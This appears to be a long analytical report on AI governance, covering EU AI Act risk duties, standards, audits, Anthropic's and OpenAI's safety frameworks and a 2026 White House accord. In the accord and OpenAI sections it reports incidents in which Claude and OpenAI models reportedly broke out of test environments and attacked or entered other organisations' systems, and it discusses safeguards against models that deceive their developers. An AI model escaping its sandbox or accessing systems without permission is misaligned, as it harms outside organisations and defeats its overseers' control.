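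Someone has to choose the €500,000 figure and the multiple of three, and no engineering test can determine either. The calculations also don't show whether the remaining four misses a year are acceptable. Four is a large improvement if nurses working without the system would miss twelve emergencies a year, but if they would miss only two, a provider that stopped after retraining would have made the hospital more dangerous.

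Under the wording "as far as possible", somebody still has to decide when to stop adding safeguards, because a company can nearly always add one more. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the phrase passes this decision to technical standards bodies and to industry practice, through the term "state of the art". They give the example of Google, which reportedly planned in January 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept in order to compete with OpenAI. If the law takes its standard from what leading companies do, a commercial decision by one of them could lower that standard.

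They recognise that reasonableness has a similar weakness, because a company gains by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They therefore want the law to favour caution when the evidence is uncertain, and want regulators and affected people to help decide what is acceptable. The Commission's 2000 paper on precaution called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility".

The final Article 9 combines parts of several drafts:

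- "As far as possible" became "in as far as technically feasible", which is close to Parliament's wording.
- Parliament's "reasonably" does not appear before "judged to be acceptable".
- Parliament's reference to involving "experts and external stakeholders" in reducing risks is also missing.
- The residual risk the provider has to judge for each hazard is now the "relevant" risk, where the Commission had written "any".

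Legal scholars still disagree about whether the AI Act's final text lets providers weigh costs. The second system in the hospital example is technically feasible, so a literal reading would require it. But Article 9 also requires measures to be "appropriate and targeted", and spending €30 million to prevent one missed emergency might not be appropriate. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further guidance to keep the Act's proportionate safeguards effective as technology changes.

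Another clause, which came from the Council of the EU, limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Taken literally, this excludes the risks that are hardest to fix. If the hospital system sometimes failed unpredictably and no affordable redesign would help, its provider could argue that Article 9 did not apply to those failures. A court would probably reject the argument, because the article also requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, but the word "reasonably" in this clause would still mainly help the provider.

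The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted *AI Risk Management* (2026) to explain the Article 9 duty in practice. Article 9 requires residual risks to be judged acceptable but does not name who makes that judgement. The draft standard assigns it to the provider, which must establish its own "objective criteria". The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Two companies selling similar hospital systems could therefore set different limits on missed emergencies and both follow the standard. The draft constrains their choice somewhat by directing providers to take the state of the art into account and by including guidance on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria. But it explains how to choose an acceptable level of risk and doesn't set one. It would be hard to write one number for every use of AI from hiring to surgery.

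### Whether acceptable risk makes AI trustworthy

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks in the Act. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions, they call the EU's idea of trust simplistic, and they think the EU is overselling what regulation can achieve. How much people trust a system might not match how trustworthy it is.

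A welfare office could use a system that very rarely makes errors and still ignore the few people the system wrongly refuses. Experts might find the risk acceptable, but a claimant would have good reason not to trust the office.

Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, agree that the Act treats trustworthiness as risk management, but they see an advantage in this. They write that trustworthiness is "no longer a matter of personal or professional opinion". Companies could claim to follow ethical principles without changing what they built, whereas the Act requires them to test systems, manage data and provide for human oversight, with fines if they don't.

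Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's claim goes too far for the final Act, which doesn't define "trustworthy" and leaves a good deal of what counts as "acceptable" to professional opinion. Their main point doesn't depend on the word "trustworthy", though, because a provider has to reduce risks whether or not the result deserves to be called that. They are right that the label implies more than the duties ensure, but removing it wouldn't change the duties.

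A provider can also comply with the Act and still face moral questions that the Act doesn't answer. *Fairness in AI systems development* (Westerstrand, 2025) compares the Act with the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice and finds that the Act gives limited support to basic liberties, equal opportunity and the least advantaged members of society. Developers may also have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, and Westerstrand doubts that compliance alone will guide them. The result depends partly on the choice of Rawls's theory, as Westerstrand acknowledges, and a comparison with another moral theory would reveal different gaps.

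Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, by contrast, makes trustworthiness more technical. He defines a system's trustworthiness as a set of commitments about matters such as accuracy, fairness and transparency, which the provider writes down in a "profile". A formula combines the system's performance on these commitments into a single level, which auditors could compare over time.

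In one example, Ferrario compares two airport identification systems that are equally accurate, one of which is faster. The faster system may count as more trustworthy, but only if the profiles include speed. The method makes trustworthiness easier to audit, but whoever writes the profile decides what the word covers, and whoever designs the formula decides whether better accuracy can make up for worse fairness.

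### Ethical wording with a process duty

IEEE 7000 has more openly moral vocabulary than any of the other texts. An organisation that uses it has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Describe how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
2. Ask stakeholders which values the system could help or harm, using several ethical traditions, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.
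3. Rank the values and record them in a register.
4. Turn the values into requirements for the system or the organisation.
5. Design the system to reduce the risk of failing those requirements.

The organisation also has to keep stakeholders informed and make each design decision traceable to a value. An assessor checks whether the organisation carried out these processes. The standard sets no minimum level of privacy, fairness or dignity that a system must reach.

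Suppose the company with the medication chatbot follows IEEE 7000, and patients say that honesty matters most to them. The company records this and writes a requirement that the chatbot must say when it is uncertain. It could still comply with the standard while selling a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, as long as it had followed the steps for handling that risk. The duty is to follow a process, and replacing "ethical value" with "design input" throughout the standard would barely change that duty.

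The ethical words may still influence which problems people notice. An engineer who has to ask about dignity may hear complaints that a search for technical hazards would miss. The process can also create a duty to achieve a specific outcome, for example if the company turns honesty into a limit on how often the chatbot states something false, though the company decides how strict that limit is.

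### Technical wording with an outcome limit

Outcome limits in plain technical language are harder to find in AI law. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come close, with an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, that would allow about one death every 100 days. Setting this limit is a grave moral judgement, expressed without moral vocabulary, that the public can see and object to. Because the limit is only indicative, a manufacturer may be able to justify a different one.

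Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The wording is as technical as that of the vehicle rules, but the clause gives no numbers. It requires only that the thresholds be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so providers largely choose the limits themselves.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban describes the output, and the recitals give the moral reasons, including human dignity and the harm of sexual violence.

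How strictly the ban applies depends on the provider's intent. If a provider didn't intend its system to make such images, the ban applies only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban is therefore much closer to a flat prohibition for a company selling a "nudification" app than for one with an ordinary image generator, which faces an evaluative standard.

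The same amendments show that plain wording can also reduce a duty. Companies that build or use AI previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had sufficient knowledge of it. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators said the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller businesses.

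### How official standards gain legal force

A provider may use any method that meets the AI Act's requirements, but if its system conforms to a "harmonised" European standard, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (*Article 40*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standard, which becomes harmonised once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

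This presumption of conformity is rebuttable, like the presumption in Colorado's 2024 act. In practice, the authority has to find evidence that a system breaks the law if its provider followed the standard, whereas a provider that uses its own method has to explain why the method is good enough. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, providers get the presumption by following a standard's mandatory clauses, such as those that use "shall".

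Standards can also affect who checks a system. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance. A provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor.

The codes of practice have less legal force. The European Union's amendments state that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

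The first standard written for the Act covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, saying it "changes everything". It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it has good evidence that it runs the required management system, but would need other evidence that its product's risks are acceptable.

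Its legal effect is also slightly uncertain. The main presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers the requirements for high-risk systems in one section of the Act, which includes Article 9 but not Article 17. However, a paragraph added in 2026, about standards that help companies comply with several EU laws at once, mentions a presumption for both that section and the one containing Article 17. Legislators therefore seem to have assumed that a standard can provide a presumption for Article 17.

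The risk-management standard is not yet in force. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft as open for public comment until 11 November 2026. If the final version keeps the draft's approach to acceptable risk, following it should help a provider show that it set criteria and applied them. The presumption of conformity probably would not also protect the limits the provider chose, because Article 40 extends it only as far as a standard covers a requirement, and the draft sets no acceptable level of risk.

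A related draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a moral word in its title but begins with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Logs are useful for finding out why a system failed. The duty to keep them comes from the Act, so the title doesn't change it, though a buyer who sees the word "trustworthiness" may expect more than record-keeping.

Work on the standards fell far behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how the two bodies asked for a small group of experts already working on the drafts to finish six of the most delayed ones. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group can write faster, but it does not answer Unver's objection that industry and technical experts dominate these bodies. Public comment only partly offsets that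 dominance, since it comes after the experts have chosen the basic approach.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. This gives the specification account some support, because legislators thought companies would struggle to meet the general duties without detailed instructions. But job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the protection.

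Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting Article 9, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

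## What auditors check and what audits have found

An auditor compares evidence with an audit criterion, the statement used to judge whether a company has met a requirement. "Responsible" can't serve as a criterion until someone defines it as evidence an auditor can look for, such as a test result or a signed document. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, the company being audited mostly does this itself, so it has a lot of influence over what the audit can find.

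### From "responsible development" to a finding

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which are measures an organisation adopts to manage its AI risks. Control A.6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify and document objectives for the responsible development of its AI systems. It must also take those objectives into account during development and build in measures to achieve them. For example, the standard's guidance says that a company that adopts fairness as an objective should include it in the design requirements, choice of data, model training and tests.

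Suppose that the maker of the hiring tool with a ratio of 0.76 applies for a certificate. Its auditor would go through roughly these steps:

1. Turn the control into questions: has the company written down its objectives, and do they affect what its developers do?
2. Collect evidence by reading the approved objectives, picking a recent release, looking for fairness in its specification and test report, and asking the developers what they did with the result.
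3. Compare the evidence with the control and with the company's own objectives. If they don't match, the auditor records a nonconformity, which is "major" if it casts doubt on whether the whole management system works.
4. Follow up. The company has to fix a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but for a minor one an acceptable plan is enough.

The result depends heavily on what the company wrote down at the start:

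| The company's objective | What the auditor finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio of at least 0.8 | The test showed 0.76, and the company released the tool without explaining why | Nonconformity |
| A ratio of at least 0.7 | The test showed 0.76, and the company released the tool | Conforms |
| Test each release and report the ratio to managers | The company tested the tool and reported 0.76 | Conforms |
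| A ratio of at least 0.8 | Nobody tested the tool, which would have scored 0.95 | Nonconformity |

The company with the strictest objective fails, although the same tool passes under a looser objective. The tool that would have scored 0.95 also fails, which is reasonable because the company released it without knowing whether it worked well. If ISO deleted "responsible" from the control, the auditor would ask for the same files and reach the same four results.

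### How much the company decides

A company can write its own objectives or choose them from another annex's list, which includes fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. It can also leave out a control if it justifies doing so in a document called the statement of applicability.

The standard does limit this freedom by requiring objectives to fit the company's AI policy, take account of applicable requirements and be measurable where practicable. It also requires an impact assessment. If the hiring company's assessment listed discrimination against women as a serious danger and none of the company's objectives or safeguards dealt with it, a good auditor would object. But the objection would be to a mismatch between documents, and the company could probably resolve it with an objective of 0.7.

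ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. The audit team must know enough about AI to judge what it sees, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. Under the general standard, a certifier can't advise a client on building its management system and then certify the result. These rules should prevent auditors with no experience of test reports from approving them, but they don't set a minimum level of fairness or safety for auditors to apply.

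The general standard also forbids companies from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself was certified. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman. A customer can't tell from the certificate how demanding Anthropic's objectives were.

### When the auditor sets the threshold

An auditor can also test the AI system directly and grade the result on the auditor's own scale. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe how their audit firm, Eticas, does this. They count at least 74 published lists of AI risks and complain that almost none explains how to test for a listed risk and grade the result.

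Their example is a chatbot that reveals personal information. They start with a requirement to prevent such leaks, which appears in some form in seven outside frameworks, and measure compliance by the share of trials in which the model repeats an email address that someone entered earlier. They then take published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, from a public benchmark. The model never revealed the address when asked without any examples. It did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model giving away an address, and in 84% after seeing three.

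Eticas converts each leak rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and here the severities were 1, 4 and 5. The worst severity determines the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. The average leak rate was 45%, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that reporting that average would hide what a buyer most needs to know, which is that the protection fails under light pressure.

The thresholds are value judgements expressed as numbers, and the company under audit doesn't set them. The top severity, 5, starts at a leak rate of 60% for information that a user typed in, but at 30% for information that the model memorised in training, because the people affected may not know they are exposed. A leak rate of 51% would therefore be rated 4 in the first case and 5 in the second.

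The method has weaknesses too. Eticas calls these thresholds a first attempt, and it keeps its thresholds for most other risks private because they are part of what it sells, so the public can't check most of the judgements. Eticas also lists leaks of information from one customer to another, but it has no test for them yet. A low grade doesn't oblige anybody to withdraw the model.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, divides trustworthiness into fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each risk, the assessor reviews the objectives, the criteria for achieving them and the measures taken, then makes an overall assessment. A system with an unacceptable residual risk isn't labelled trustworthy, however many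 measures the developer has documented.

That is stricter than checking for a management system, but somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable for each product. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that software for analysing job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

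The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The published summary includes the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data.

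Selection rates for combinations of sex and race can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate rates. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants each have a selection rate of 50%, but white women and Black men are selected at two-thirds the rate of the other two groups. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, so an audit could find no disparity even if the tool rejected every disabled applicant.

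There is no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very low ratio, although applicants could still sue under other discrimination laws. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

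The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the human decision. The employer is the first to decide whether its tool meets this test, and an outsider can't see how a recruiter weighs a score. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

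Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold from federal guidelines. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion could also explain the high ratios, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring tools perform in general.

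Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found disagreement even about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors. The law's formula is exact, but auditors can't apply it without that data.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

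The specification account predicts that exact duties make breaches easier to prove. New York's law is exact about the calculation but vague about which tools it covers, and the department rarely looked for breaches. The comptroller's results suggest that the department missed some, though even perfect enforcement would mainly lead to more published ratios.

### Two kinds of outside review at Anthropic

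Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for one outside review of whether the company followed its procedures and another of whether its Risk Reports are convincing.

The procedural review takes place about once a year. Reviewers can settle most of what it covers from dates and records. For example, they could check that Anthropic published each Risk Report on time, gave the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and updated its board each quarter on reports of possible non-compliance by staff. These checks are useful because Anthropic has missed one of its deadlines before.

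People reviewing a Risk Report receive a nearly complete version and assess whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with its main claims. They can recommend ways to reduce the risks, and they comment on whether Anthropic's redactions in the public version were justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their conclusions within 30 days of receiving the report. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

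In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR found that the report had understated how much AI progress at the company was accelerating. A procedural review could easily have missed this, because the report could have come out on time, contained every required section and gone to all the right people with the same low estimate in it.

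METR could reach its conclusion because it had expertise and access. Its separate assessment that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, but readers have to take much of METR's argument on trust.

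The policy requires this kind of review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions have removed important information from the report. A model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide alone that a report is too heavily redacted. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

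Anthropic has tried to make the reviewers independent. Their organisation can't have a financial stake in the company, and they can't have family or romantic relationships with anyone there. Their organisation's income also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, because Anthropic wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. It calls the arrangement an experiment, since no established profession does this work.

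An outside reviewer who criticizes the report can't stop a release, and the review may finish after the board has seen it. Unlike a missed deadline, METR's finding is an expert disagreement rather than a breach. Still, the public learned more about the risk from that disagreement than it would have from an audit that found every procedure had been followed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The two-page text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of it. The signatories declare every company responsible for developing its technology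 "safely and in a way that builds trust".

The accord then sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
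4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The first layer includes an outcome duty, under which companies must prevent their models from hacking technical systems or gaining unintended access to them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this duty to a series of incidents, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

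The outside auditor only has to determine whether the company's monitoring operated as intended. The company decides what "as intended" means, much as ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives. Suppose that a company designs its monitoring to catch a model that attacks more than ten outside computers. If the model attacks nine and no alarm sounds, the monitoring has operated as intended, although the company has broken its promise about hacking. The auditor could mention the broken promise, but the assignment does not require it.

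*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

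So a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. This is harmless if the auditor uses the month to prepare, and it might help if the company listens to the auditor's advice on the standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards and then checks compliance with them is partly checking their own work.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so the minimum could differ between companies. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could still produce a common minimum.

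The accord also doesn't define "independent", as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. She gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that state what the auditor left out. Her objection is sound, although her firm sells such audits, would probably gain from these rules and certified Anthropic, one of the signatories. New York's hiring law, despite its faults, does bar auditors who helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in it.

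According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duty or penalty, so its moral wording doesn't make the audits stricter, though it could embarrass a company that skipped them. By contrast, Illinois law now requires annual independent audits, which legislators in California and New York had dropped from their bills.

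### Paperwork in industrial safety audits

Industrial companies have commissioned safety audits for decades, so there is more evidence about what those audits lead people to do. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied 327 corrective actions from 71 audits. These are the steps a company has to take to address problems the auditor found. Most of the actions dealt with paperwork and administrative systems, for example by updating a document or completing a form, and few dealt directly with a physical hazard.

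Correcting paperwork could save an electrician's life if the instructions for cutting the power to a machine are wrong. We can't tell from the study how many accidents the audits prevented, or whether AI auditors will behave the same way. But the findings are a reason not to assume that an audit of "safety" will be mainly about danger. Even with that word in front of them, the auditors produced mostly corrections to documents, much as Michael Power's account of auditing would predict.

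What auditors examine seems to depend mostly on the criteria and the evidence they can get. Vocabulary has more influence when a criterion is vague, since an auditor who reads "responsible" may ask about discrimination where one who reads "effective" would not. It can also affect which objectives a company thinks of. Once the criterion is written, a small change in what it requires matters more than a change of tone. If the White House accord required auditors to check whether controls were "sufficient to prevent unauthorised access" rather than "operating as intended", the wording would be just as dry, but auditors would have to try to get past the controls.

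## Disputes over what the words require

People can read even a precise criterion in two ways, and under most company safety policies nobody outside the company can decide which reading applies. During 2026 a watchdog group and several state attorneys general tried to hold OpenAI to its own words, some technical and some everyday. No court has found OpenAI liable in any of these disputes, so the breaches described here are allegations.

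### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework requires for a High model.

The disagreement concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks of High cybersecurity capability, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI will require. Among them are safeguards against misalignment, whose purpose is to stop a model that deceives its developers or works against them. Each side relies on a different column:

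| | Midas Project and other critics | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording relied on | Safeguards column: protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | Risk column: "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's own controls |
| When the safeguards apply | Whenever OpenAI uses a High model widely inside the company | Only if the model can also carry out long operations without human direction |
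| GPT-5.3-Codex | Needed them | Did not need them |

Any breach would therefore lie in how OpenAI used the model internally, and not in the public release that drew attention to it.

In the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed the safeguards. It had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

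On the text alone, the critics have a better argument than OpenAI. The safeguards column doesn't say that the misalignment safeguards are required only when the danger in the risk column exists. Elsewhere, the framework lists claims OpenAI can make to show that its protections against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. That suggests OpenAI had to demonstrate a lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, and couldn't use it as a reason to skip the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's reading does have some support in the text. The safeguards seem to be there to deal with the danger in the risk column, so it would make sense to require them only when that danger exists.

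The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson said in February that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in hacking ability either, and treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

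US government testers had watched the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. This makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out, but doesn't prove that the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires enough independent action to carry out something like a whole cyberattack. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the kind of report the critics thought it owed.

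Midas argued that SB 53's duty to follow a published framework made OpenAI's commitments legally binding. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives Midas's own account of the dispute and points out that no independent body can settle such a question before a model is released.

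### A second allegation, about missing ratings

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic had already done. The framework covers "loss of control", which includes a developer's inability to reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories of risk and give it a tier from one to three in each.

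By September, Midas was alleging at least three breaches of SB 53, because OpenAI had released three models or previews without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but Midas says that policy has no assessment for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

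OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise the results of its framework's risk assessments in its report on each new model, so a missing result would still need an explanation. Anyone can search a report for a tier, whereas the February dispute depended on how to read two columns of a table together. The specification account predicts this, except that the precise wording has so far exposed a possible breach without leading to any known penalty.

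### Whether an OpenAI model was "Critical"

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High. A model reaches "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it meets either of these conditions:

- The exploit condition: with no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
- The strategy condition: it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

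Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on ratings and safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had probably reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said "a plain reading" supported that conclusion. He also noticed a possible loophole, since the attack might not have used the most severe flaws and so might not satisfy the words "of all severity levels".

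That loophole affects only the exploit condition. To claim that the strategy condition wasn't met, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack wasn't novel, that its target wasn't well defended, or that the models had more than a general goal to work from. Novelty would be hard to deny, because the framework gives the use of previously unknown flaws as an example of a novel operation, and OpenAI had said the attack used such a flaw. Whether the target was "hardened", the framework's word for well defended, is easier to dispute because the table doesn't explain the term.

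OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical, and said Astra had not been involved in the attack. OpenAI had therefore not given that designation to the models that were involved, but the announcement does not explain why.

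People could also disagree about whether OpenAI halted Astra's development. After the attack, it paused some training for two weeks, and on 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the largest planned training run as still on hold while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

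A critic could object that smaller-scale training is still development. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating, or that it had already specified the safeguards, which is all the halting clause requires. Another part of the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development.

The framework probably had some effect even though nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it delayed parts of the model's development and release and extended its new monitoring to all uses of Astra with software tools. It estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The July attack gave OpenAI reasons to do much of this anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the word "Critical" caused.

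OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it still described both that revision and the clarification it had promised in February as future work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company is "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI didn't break a promise, because "expect" expresses a forecast, but it ended up applying wording it had expected to replace by then.

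### SB 53's rule against misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their published frameworks either. A false statement is generally material if it could affect the decision of someone relying on it.

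The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly called a dangerous model harmless would not be protected. A court would decide what was reasonable.

If California accused OpenAI of misleading the public about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could point out that it had published its reading of the disputed clause in the same document as the High rating, which is good evidence of honesty. It would still have to show that the reading was reasonable, and the ambiguity of its own wording would help. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

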